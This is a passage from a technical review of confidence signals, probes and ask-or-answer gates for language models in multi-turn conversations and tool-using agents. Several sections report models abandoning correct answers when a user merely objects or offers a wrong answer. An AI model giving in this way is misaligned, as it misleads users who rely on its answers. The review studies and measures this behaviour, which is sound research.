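Probes trained on single questions failed on these dialogues. Kamiński and colleagues tested the four smaller models, and for three of them the AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 at the middle and late layers, where the probes had worked best on single questions. The first one or two layers gave 0.77 to 0.85, which Kamiński and colleagues attribute partly to surface wording. In 74–98% of conversations, the probe classified the information as sufficient too early, by an average of 1.3 to 2.3 turns. The conversations have only three to five turns, so a system using this probe would stop asking questions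 far too soon.

Probes trained on the dialogues themselves looked much better, with AUROCs of about 0.93. All turns of a conversation stayed on the same side of the split. But the later a turn comes, the likelier it is to be answerable, so Kamiński and colleagues also compared turns with the same number, such as every third turn:

| Predictor | All turns | Turns with the same number |
|---|---|---|
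| Probe trained on dialogues | 0.93 | 0.79–0.81 |
| TF-IDF on the user's messages | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| How far through the conversation the turn is | 0.93 | about 0.81 |

The probe is no better than counting words or knowing how far through the conversation a turn is, though a live system can't know the latter.

One of the conversations suggests why the task is hard. A user baking muffins for a fraundraiser mentions six trays, then 12 muffins per tray, then a price of two dollars each, and finally that a quarter of the muffins will be given away. The label changes to answerable only after the fourth fact. A dialogue-trained probe on Qwen3.5-9B put the probability that each turn was underspecified at 99.5%, 79%, 35% and 40%. The third value is too low, since a fact was still missing, and the fourth should have dropped below it.

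But after three facts, 6 × 12 × 2 = 144 dollars looks like a complete answer. The only sign that something is missing is the user's phrase "the muffins I do sell". The label depends on a script that the model can't see, so even a perfect reader would sometimes disagree with it. This limits how much we can infer about a model from a low score on the benchmark, although real users also leave out facts that nobody could guess.

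The dialogue-trained probe may still have some practical use. When it was later tested as a gate, it identified underspecified turns much better than chance, but this didn't reliably improve the final answers.

### Wording, difficulty and knowledge

The dialogue results show that a high AUROC isn't enough to justify saying, as researchers often do, that a probe reads what the model knows. The model computes its hidden state from the text, so a probe on the prompt can't use any fact about the conversation that isn't in the text. But a probe can show that the model has turned the text into something more useful than the words themselves. On the mathematics problems it apparently has, because two nearly identical problems can have different labels and TF-IDF can't tell them apart. In dialogue, a word count does just as well as the probe, so the probe provides no evidence that the model has worked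 out whether it has enough information.

The failure of the single-turn probes shows only that the direction they learned doesn't carry over to conversations. A model might still represent whether it has enough information, but in a way that these linear probes miss or at a token that the researchers didn't read.

The main alternative explanation for a success probe's accuracy is that it detects question difficulty. Hard questions are hard for most models, so a probe could predict failure by recognising them, without any information specific to the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their probes predicted how hard students found a problem (rank correlations of 0.83–0.87) much better than how often the model solved it (0.40–0.64).

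Kadavath and colleagues tested for self-knowledge by training P(IK) on two models with the same architecture but different training text, then comparing the scores on questions that only one model got right. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other did (46% versus 41% for the first model, and 48% versus 41% for the second). The score therefore contains a little information specific to the model. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a separate model can estimate a model's success about as well as the model itself can.

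Kirin controls for question difficulty by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. It tested a small model that runs the same layers several times for each token. A probe on the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer, scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs of answers to logic questions. The probe must therefore be detecting something about the attempt itself. But a fine-tuned language model given only the text of those 48 tokens did about as well, so much of that information was visible in the text.

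Only an intervention can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Slobodkin and colleagues showed that changing the hidden states changes how often models decline questions about a passage, as did Lavi and colleagues. Kirin tried to use probe directions to make the model reason better, but none of the attempts worked. Kamiński and colleagues planned an intervention but didn't run it, so it remains unknown whether the directions their probes found in conversations affect what the models do.

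## How the signals react when a user repeats, agrees or objects

Suppose a model answers "Bogor" after four clues, and the user replies "Are you sure?" The clues haven't changed, so a signal that estimates whether they are enough should stay the same. In real conversations, people often repeat a question, agree, or object without giving a reason. If the signal changes anyway, a system that relies on it may ask a needless question or stop asking too early. The placebo clues in the city game test for this with an exchange that adds no information, but they don't put pressure on the model.

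An objection can still carry some evidence, because the user may know something. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured how much weight a model gives it. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was a city's, then told it what another model had answered and how often that model was right. (The other model didn't exist.) Suppose Gemma gives its own answer an 80% chance, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, Gemma's confidence should fall to

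$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = 0.63$$

When Gemma could not see its first answer, an adviser's disagreement moved its confidence, on average, 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, and agreement moved it 1.1 times as far. If its initial confidence was below 0.77, Gemma usually switched to the choice of an adviser who was right half the time, which is no better than guessing on a two-option question.

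Showing Gemma its first answer again raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21, although this added no information. In an ordinary chat, the context always includes the model's earlier answers.

### Separating an objection from the answer it contains

A user who writes "No, it's Chiang Mai" both objects and supplies an answer. Tran separates the two. A model answers a short factual question, and the user then sends one of several fixed messages. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B on 200 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, 119 of which it got right the first time:

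| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Says the answer is correct | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| Objects, gives no answer | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| Objects, gives the correct answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| Gives the correct answer only | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| Objects, gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |
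| Gives a wrong answer only | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |

(At least four fifths of the 15 right answers "lost" after an objection with the correct answer are scoring errors.)

Tran concludes that models change their answers because of the answer the user supplies, not because of the objection. This is well supported for correcting errors. In every full-size combination of model and dataset that Tran kept, supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. But an objection alone can still do a lot of harm. When the user objected without supplying an answer, Qwen lost 71 of its 119 right answers.

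Newer models may be harder to sway. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla report that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted attempts to manipulate them in all five domains tested. The models Tran tested are open-weight and have at most 32 billion parameters.

### Four signals on the same conversations

Tran measured stated confidence, P(True), sequence likelihood and a hidden-state probe on the same transcripts. *Sequence likelihood* is a kind of average of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer. For an answer with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it is

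$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid \text{all earlier text})\right)$$

This is the geometric mean, so an answer doesn't score lower just for being long. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.76.

The probe is a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden states, averaged over the answer's tokens. Tran trained it to predict whether first-turn answers were right, then froze it and applied it to the second turn.

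The table shows how far each signal moved on average between the two turns for Qwen2.5 7B, next to the change in accuracy:

| User's second message | Accuracy | Stated | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.03 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.03 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects, gives a wrong answer | −0.15 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
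| Objects, gives the correct answer | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user only repeats the question, P(True) is the only signal that stays the same, as it should. Likelihood rises, probably because the first answer is now in the context and repeated text is easy to predict. Gemma's rise of 0.21 after seeing its own answer may have the same cause.

P(True) also stayed flat when the user supplied the correct answer, even though accuracy rose by 25 points. It rose by only 0.15 on the answers that changed from wrong to right. It was far better at detecting when a misleading message turned a right answer into a wrong one, falling by 0.85 in those cases.

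Only some of these results held in four other models. When the user asked again, P(True) still moved by no more than 0.03 in all four, and likelihood rose in three. Stated confidence fell consistently only in Qwen2.5 7B. In Phi-4, it rose after all four messages.

Tran also scored the signals before and after the objection with a wrong answer, using the 195 questions for which Qwen2.5 7B stated a usable number both times:

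| Signal | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |

On first answers, P(True) has no clear advantage over likelihood or the probe. After one misleading message, it is clearly better than both, and stated confidence has overtaken them too. A developer who tested only first answers would miss this difference. The lower ECE for stated confidence after the message isn't a real improvement, because the average stated number was about 0.3 below accuracy both before the message (0.28 against 0.59) and after it (0.10 against 0.44).

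A decline in stated confidence may give some warning that a model is about to change its answer. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) used up to four persuasive messages on six models and found that stated confidence declined over several turns before the answer changed. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model will keep its answer.

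Asking a model to state its confidence can change whether it gives in to the user. Huang and colleagues found that in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, models gave in more often when they had to state their confidence along with each answer. GPT-4o mini's resistance dropped by 19 percentage points on average, while two small models mostly became more resistant. Asking for the confidence estimate in a separate call, and keeping it out of the conversation, should avoid the problem.

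### What the frozen probe follows

The probe was trained to separate right answers from wrong ones, but when the user asked Qwen2.5 7B to answer again, the probe's score rose by 0.38 on wrong answers that stayed wrong. The score also rose by 0.64 on answers that the user had corrected. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the model's current answer, whether or not that answer is true.

That explanation doesn't fit all the results. After misleading persuasion, the probe's score rose by 0.27 on wrong answers that stayed wrong, but fell by 0.03 over all answers. It must have fallen by about 0.23 on answers that were right at first, even though the model kept three quarters of them. The abandoned answers account for only part of this, since their scores fell by 0.35 on average in Tran's follow-up analysis. A probe that works less well on second-turn hidden states could raise low scores and lower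 high ones, but it should also have lowered the scores of right answers when the user only asked again, and on average those barely moved.

The finding also holds for only some of the models. When Tran trained and tested the probe on the same questions, it rose on persistent errors in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. When Tran left the test questions out of the training data, the rise remained at 0.32 for Qwen2.5 7B and fell to between 0.12 and 0.20 for Llama 3 8B. It was close to zero for Qwen2 7B, negative for Mistral 7B and Phi-4, and inconsistent for Qwen2.5 14B.

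Most of these analyses are exploratory. Tran preregistered two predictions, and neither was confirmed. The first was that the probe would predict correctness after persuasion better than stated confidence does, but its advantage of 0.06 was too small to distinguish from chance. The second was that stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell.

Other work gives independent reasons to distrust a frozen probe in conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to general yes/no questions. They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the model talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. On questions about the conversation's subject, the probe then scored false answers higher than true ones. Its scores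 on general science questions stayed roughly the same, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the change.

### Errors that survive being asked again

Qwen2.5 7B corrected none of its 81 wrong answers when first asked to answer again, and only two by the fifth turn of repeated requests. Asking in a fresh chat corrected none, but Tran ran the model at temperature zero, so the same question should mostly produce the same wrong answer. Offering the option to abstain didn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well. The model abstained on 94% of the persistent errors, but also on 62% of its right answers.

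Supplying the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the wording. Two preregistered follow-ups on four models had similar results. Under the main scoring rule, every message that didn't contain an answer fixed less than 15% of the errors.

A user who knows the answer has little reason to ask, so Tran also tried retrieved text. A search program ranked sentences from the documents that come with each TriviaQA question, and the user's next message included one of them. The best-ranked sentence that contained the answer fixed 67–76% of persistent errors across the four models, while the best-ranked one without it fixed only 2–12%. Sentences without the answer also lowered accuracy on questions the models had answered correctly, from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

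This suggests checking that a passage contains the answer before using it to correct a model, but a system can run that check only if it already has the answer. When Tran searched the passages for the model's own answer instead, the method fixed only 2–12% of errors.

### Calibrating each turn separately

Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues tried to get models to change their answers to trivia questions, using objections such as "Are you certain about that?" and claims that most people would disagree. Only one of their eight kinds of message names an alternative answer. Their measure, *ECE@T*, is the ordinary ECE computed only on the answers given at turn $T$. Each conversation ends when the model changes its answer or after five turns. Scores for later turns therefore cover only conversations in which the model had kept its answer until then.

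To improve calibration, they train a small neural network called MTCal:

1. For each turn, they sort the answers into bins by sequence likelihood.
2. They compute the share of right answers in each bin. If answers at turn 2 with a likelihood between 0.8 and 0.9 are right 40% of the time, the target for each of them is 0.4.
3. They train the network to predict these targets from the language model's last-layer hidden states, averaged over the text. The language model itself doesn't change.

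The table gives the ECE on TriviaQA at the first and second turns, as percentages:

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 22.0 / 41.7 | 43.6 / 58.2 | 26.4 / 30.9 |
| Sampled confidence | 19.8 / 28.1 | 15.0 / 25.5 | 30.7 / 36.2 |
| Sequence likelihood | 6.4 / 26.4 | 24.1 / 33.4 | 10.2 / 15.5 |
| P(True) | 22.9 / 32.5 | 31.4 / 38.3 | 25.7 / 27.4 |
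| MTCal | 5.0 / 2.3 | 7.7 / 3.1 | 8.3 / 9.2 |

Every untrained signal became less calibrated after one objection. With likelihood as the signal, Llama became overconfident, and in about 24% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. MTCal, which separates the turns in training, kept its expected calibration error (ECE) below 10% at both turns, but the same network trained on all turns together had an ECE of 21.3% for Llama at the second turn.

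MTCal's advantage is much smaller on the Brier score, which also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones. Over all turns, MTCal scored 0.200 against 0.222 for plain sequence likelihood on Llama, and 0.138 against 0.159 on Gemma. MTCal's targets depend only on the turn and the likelihood, so a lookup table indexed by those two values could match the targets without using hidden states. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure AUROC, so it is unclear how much better MTCal is at picking out wrong answers.

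A confidence score may have reason to change even when the user adds no information. In one example, a model was asked for the first monarch of the House of Lancaster and answered "Henry IV", and MTCal put its confidence at 0.65. The user objected twice without giving a reason, the model kept its answer, and the score rose to 0.69 and then 0.75. When the model switched to "Henry of Grosmont", the score fell to 0.44. If models abandon wrong answers more readily than right ones, keeping an answer despite objections may be evidence that it is right. A measure of whether the model has enough information should still have stayed the same, because the objections added none about the House of Lancaster.

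### When two studies both report "confidence"

In Tran's transcripts, asking again lowers Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence but raises its sequence likelihood. So a result about "confidence" in conversation means little unless the reader knows which signal was measured.

Even the same signal can behave differently in two studies. Tran's study and one by Zhaohan Zhang's group both measured stated confidence in Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA. After persuasion, the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38 in Tran's study and rose from 0.44 to 0.58 in the other. The studies used different persuasive messages and grading methods, so the cause can't be determined from the published figures.

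The text before an answer can also affect which signal looks better. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when computing its likelihood. Across five models and four datasets, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. Likelihood scored 0.57 when the answer followed the question alone, and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that produced it. Most of the difference came from the instructions in the prompt. In a conversation, the text before the answer grows with every message, so an answer's likelihood can change between turns even if the answer and the evidence for it stay the same.

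## Turning a score into a decision to answer or ask

A confidence score affects a conversation only through a *gate*, a rule that compares the score with a threshold to determine whether the model answers, asks a question or declines. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how much trouble a question causes. Someone has to judge both separately, because the score doesn't measure either.

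### The decision rule

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs $L$, and declining is worth 0. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, the average value of answering is

$$p - L(1-p) = (1+L)p - L$$

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses $L$ points, and asking scores 0. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score from answering is $p - L(1-p)$, which is above zero when $p > L/(1+L)$. If $L$ is 4, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

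Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating it in benchmark instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and it loses $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. A threshold of 0.8 gives a penalty of 4 points, as above.

A question adds a third option. Suppose it costs $k$, in the user's time and patience, and raises the chance of a right answer from $p$ to $q$. Asking and then answering is worth $(1+L)q - L - k$, which is better than answering at once when

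$$q - p > \frac{k}{1+L}$$

With $L = 4$ and $k = 0.5$, the question has to raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. It also has to be better than declining, which requires $q$ to be above $(L+k)/(1+L)$, or 90%. Here are some invented cases with those costs:

| Case | $p$ | $q$ | Answer now | Ask, then answer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clues, and the user knows a deciding one | 0.25 | 0.95 | −2.75 | 0.25 | Ask |
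| Garden clue given, but the model never learned about the garden and the user has little to add | 0.25 | 0.30 | −2.75 | −3.00 | Decline |
| Answer likely, one detail open | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Ask |
| Answer almost certain | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Answer |

The model has the same low score in the first two cases, but a question is worth asking only in the first. A low score alone doesn't justify a question, because the user must also be able to supply something useful and the model must be able to use it. A question can also be worthwhile when the score is high enough to answer, as in the third case.

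The formula undervalues some questions because it ignores the model's option to decline after hearing the reply. Suppose 70% of possible replies would settle the answer and 30% would leave the model with a 50% chance of being right. The average $q$ is 85%, below the 90% needed. But if the model answers after the helpful replies and otherwise declines, the question is worth $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$, so it should ask.

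Decision theorists call this kind of calculation, which averages over the possible replies, the *value of information*. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) used it to rank clarifying questions about written posts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model do the whole calculation. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want, simulates the replies to several candidate questions, and asks the best one only if its expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking.

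Dong and colleagues compared this with simpler policies in a guessing game where naming an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best simple policy changed with the penalty for each question, so a threshold tuned for one penalty may not suit another. The best policy was a confidence threshold of 0.9 at a penalty of 0.01 or 0.02, always asking five questions at 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 at 0.10, and asking no questions at 0.20.

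The value-of-information method beat the best simple policy at the three lower costs and did worse at the two higher ones. At a cost of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. A model with accurate estimates of $p$ and $q$ should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, so this one must have overestimated how much its questions would help.

Users can also correct a wrong answer without being asked, which makes mistakes less serious and questions less necessary. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes these corrections in the calculation. In tests on ambiguous questions with Llama 3.1 8B, its method asked fewer questions when a simulated user could correct answers, while the other methods asked more. On household tasks, the method satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences with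 about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask, which satisfied 44%.

### Why a threshold needs calibration

A threshold of 80% works as intended only if the scores are calibrated. Suppose answers with a score of 0.9 are right 60% of the time. With $L = 4$, the system gives these answers and loses an average of 1 point on each, which can happen even when the AUROC is excellent.

When the choice is between answering and declining, a developer can correct for poor calibration by grading some examples and moving the threshold to the score at which 80% of answers are right. Choosing between answering and asking requires scores that are calibrated over a wider range, because the choice depends on the difference between two probabilities. If the scores are badly calibrated, a rise of 0.1 might mean a gain in accuracy of 2 percentage points or of 40. The system also has to estimate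 $q$ before it sees the reply.

A threshold that works on one kind of question can fail on another, since calibration carries over less well than ranking. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to judge Qwen3-14B's answers and calibrated it on TriviaQA. Using this component instead of a calibrated P(True) score raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the same component with the same calibration scored worse than declining every question.

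Moon had a similar result with P(True). A threshold of 0.75, applied to scores calibrated on TriviaQA, did worse on the PopQA dataset than telling the models to reply with either an answer or "I abstain".

A transferred threshold can also be too strict. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold set on one multiple-choice test led Qwen and Gemma models to answer no questions on another. Kamiński and colleagues trained a hidden-state probe on some kinds of unanswerable question and used it as a gate on others. The gate was too strict on mathematics problems and too lenient on SQuAD 2.0 questions. Half the questions in each set were answerable, but in the two models they analysed, the gate declined 94–99% of the mathematics problems and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Yet the probe usually ranked questions by answerability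 better than chance within each dataset. Across all four models they tested, a one-line instruction to abstain did 5 to 9 percentage points better than the gate.

Telling the model the threshold and letting it decide would be simpler. Moon tried this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line about replying "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed the rate, which fell by 0.8 percentage points. The threshold still had little effect when the prompt also stated the probability that the model's answer was right, so poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

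Larger models may do somewhat better. Moon cites an earlier case study in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than a policy of always abstaining. For now, it seems safer to compare the score with the threshold in code outside the model.

### A gate tested on conversations

Kamiński and colleagues also turned the probes they had trained on dialogues into a gate for their benchmark conversations, in which a user reveals one requirement per message. At each turn, the gate works as follows:

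1. A probe trained on other conversations scores the turn.
2. Platt scaling turns the score into a probability that the task is still underspecified.
3. If the probability is at least 50%, a fixed instruction tells the model to ask about the most important missing requirement. Otherwise the model replies as usual.

A simulated user answers the model's questions. GPT-5.6 Terra chooses which unrevealed requirement answers each question, and the simulated user sends that requirement word for word, so the reply can't reveal anything else. If the question is too general, the user sends the next requirement in the script. If no requirement answers the question, the user replies that there are no further details. A human checked 60 of these exchanges and judged 56 correct.

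The researchers compared the probe gate with three policies that need no probe: plain generation, a prompt to ask when unsure, and a recap that repeats all the user's messages before the final answer. They also built three reference gates that use the same instruction to ask but fire at different times. The *oracle gate* uses the true labels and fires whenever a necessary requirement is missing. The *position gate* fires until the user has revealed everything in the script, including unnecessary details. The *random gate* fires as often as the probe gate in each conversation, but at random turns.

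The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended in success:

| Policy | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Prompt to ask when unsure | 75.9 | 81.1 | 45.9 | 76.6 |
| Recap | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |
| Probe gate | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Oracle gate | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Random gate | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
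| Position gate | 82.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 91.5 |

The probe gate is good at choosing when to ask. When it fired, the turn was underspecified 74–88% of the time, compared with 54–58% for the random gate. It fired on 68–90% of the underspecified turns, and its success rate was within 8 percentage points of the oracle gate's for every model.

But this didn't reliably improve the results. The probe gate was clearly better than plain generation for Granite and Gemma, clearly worse for Qwen, and not distinguishable from it for Ministral. It never beat the recap, and was about 14 points behind it for Qwen and Granite.

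Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem is mostly how models use clarifications. Perfect labels would add at most 8 points, and for Qwen even the oracle gate did worse than plain generation. Conversations in which the probe gate missed a turn and the model answered too early also had a success rate within 4 points of the others.

In the muffin conversation, for example, the gate didn't fire at the third turn, so the model gave $144 as the amount the user would raise. It corrected this to $108 after the user mentioned the muffins to be given away.

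That correction also points to a weakness in the test. The simulated user eventually reveals every requirement whether or not the model asks, so asking affects only when the model learns each one. In the decision rule, $q$ can't be much higher than $p$, and the test doesn't penalize a premature answer that the model later corrects. A real user might have left with the figure of $144. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that asking is useless when users wouldn't otherwise supply the missing facts.

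Better timing could improve on the oracle gate's results. The oracle gate's labels mark when the list of necessary requirements is complete, not when a particular model is likely to succeed. The position gate kept asking questions for longer than the oracle gate and did better by 4 to 10 points for all four models.

Some of the shortfall also comes from the questions the model asks. In 62–77% of conversations with the probe gate, it asked at least one question that none of the remaining requirements could answer. The gate's success rate was about 10 points lower for Qwen and 19 points lower for Granite in an earlier version of the test, where the user couldn't answer questions at all.

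Kamiński and colleagues tried a threshold based on costs too, which did no better overall than 50% and reduced Gemma's success rate to 40.7%. If $\kappa$ is the cost of an exchange, $\lambda$ the extra cost of a needless question and $a$ the model's accuracy on answerable tasks, the threshold is

$$\tau^* = \frac{\kappa + \lambda - 1 + a}{a + \lambda}$$

This is the right threshold if asking a question on an underspecified turn carries only a penalty of $\kappa$ and always leads to a correct answer. That assumes $q = 1$, which is far too optimistic for these models.

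### Working out what to ask

A model may detect that it lacks information but fail to identify what is missing. *KnowGuard* (2025), a paper on clinical reasoning, criticizes methods that measure only a model's confidence for this reason. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the two abilities separately with MT-InfoSeek, a benchmark of 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, gene regulation, medicine and general knowledge.

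For most of the problems, the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer is known. For example, suppose an animal can swim and must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Three facts are always enough to identify it: whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. The benchmark includes versions of each problem with different answers, so a model can't do well by guessing the most likely answer.

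On the logic problems, models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one only 0.6% of the time, but they were bad at judging how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. They were worse still at naming the missing facts. No model chose exactly the right set more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or 20% when three were. Telling the models how many to choose helped only a little. They could solve the problems once they had the facts, so reasoning wasn't the obstacle.

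Requiring an exact match is a harsh test, because a model in a conversation doesn't have to plan every question in advance. When a model's first question was useless but its second was relevant, it ended up with enough information almost as often as when both were relevant. The difference was at most 5 percentage points for 12 of 14 models.

Asking over several turns often worked better than asking the same number of questions at once, perhaps because the model can use each reply to decide what to ask next or whether to stop. In the animal example, if the first reply is that the animal has gills, it must be a shark and the other two questions are unnecessary. An exception was a set of school mathematics problems, where limiting models to one question per turn often made them stop early and guess.

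On medical problems taken from diagnostic guidelines, models that asked questions in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they eventually collected every necessary fact. The tests covered models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer models may do better.

MT-InfoSeek also independently supports Kamiński and colleagues' view that models use clarifications badly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave several models the same finished set of questions and replies from games of Twenty Questions. Stronger models identified the answer more often, so some failures came from poor use of the replies.

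Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) showed with the *MediQ* benchmark that the option to ask can even make a model perform worse. They turned medical exam questions into consultations. An "expert" model starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and can question a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis or treatment. The simulated patient replies with facts from the full record.

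When they could ask questions, models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 asked none in most cases. Their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they had to answer immediately from the same starting information. Li, Balachandran and colleagues then added a separate step in which the model explained its reasoning and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. They averaged the rating over three attempts, and the model asked another question whenever the average was too low. For GPT-3.5, this raised accuracy by 22.3% over the basic version and closed about half the accuracy gap between answering from the starting information and answering from the full record.

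The written reasoning mainly improved the questions and did little to improve the timing. In the basic version, GPT-3.5 often repeated itself or asked for things that weren't in the record. Removing the repeated questions and rewriting the conversation as a paragraph, without adding any facts, raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, which made it more accurate than when it answered immediately. The recap that helped in Kamiński and colleagues' experiment also gave the model information it already had in a more convenient form.

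However, accuracy on MediQ is an imperfect measure of how well a model asks questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues report on the MT-InfoSeek project page that a 30-billion-parameter model gets 60–70% of the cases right from the starting information alone. Their benchmark therefore also records whether the replies a model has collected are enough to determine the answer, regardless of what the model then answers.

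### When the model questions itself

A model can also direct its questions to another copy of itself. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems that already contain all the information needed. A "student" model pauses partway through a solution and drafts several questions. For each one, a probe uses the student's hidden states before and after the question to predict how often the student will reach the right answer.

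If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the question with the highest prediction goes to a "teacher", usually the same model. The student then uses the reply to rewrite the uncertain step.

The predictions were fairly accurate, with Brier scores from 0.157 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.121 for the largest. In the more selective version, a separate model that grades reasoning steps determined when to check the gate. The gate then fired on 539 solutions, of which 51% had been wrong without the intervention. When the researchers intervened without a gate, only 21% of the solutions had been wrong. The gate therefore did find weak solutions, but asking questions raised accuracy by only 0.22 percentage points where the gate fired and by 0.03 points overall.

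Although the average change was small, accuracy changed a lot in both directions. It fell by 13.8 points where all five original attempts had been right, and rose by 19.3 points in the only 28 cases where all five had been wrong. Some of this would happen even without any questions, because a new set of attempts cannot score above five out of five or below zero.

Luo and colleagues describe the result as a gap between detecting an error and recovering from it. The decision rule gives a reason to expect this gap. When the teacher is the same model with the same information, its reply adds no outside information, so $q$ stays close to $p$ however accurate the probe is. Even a small penalty for asking then outweighs the gain.

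## Agents that use tools: acting, asking and abstaining

When a model's output is an action, such as cancelling a booking or deleting a file, a mistake can be permanent. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can look up a missing fact with a tool, so it needs to ask the user only about what it can't find that way. Its steps are also harder to grade, because different searches or edits can lead to the same result and there is rarely one correct action at each step.

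Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a flight to Rome but has two bookings there. The agent may be able to cancel either booking but lack the information to tell which one the user means. Because this uncertainty is about the goal, the agent should ask the user. If the request is clear and the agent is uncertain about its next action, such as which of forty search results to choose, it should usually search again.

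Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls are irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is based on a sample of almost a million tool calls that Claude classified.

### Why one uncertainty score is not enough

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into *epistemic* uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which nothing can reduce. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that this division breaks down once a model can ask questions. The request to cancel the Rome flight doesn't specify which booking to cancel. No amount of training would resolve this, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric, but one question to the user would, so it is also epistemic. If the agent decides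 not to ask, the uncertainty becomes aleatoric again. The label therefore can't help the agent decide whether to ask, because it depends on that decision.

They propose treating *underspecification* as a source of uncertainty in its own right. They write the probability of an output $y$, given the conversation $x$, as an average over the tasks $t$ that the user might have in mind:

$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid t)\,P(t \mid x)\,dt$$

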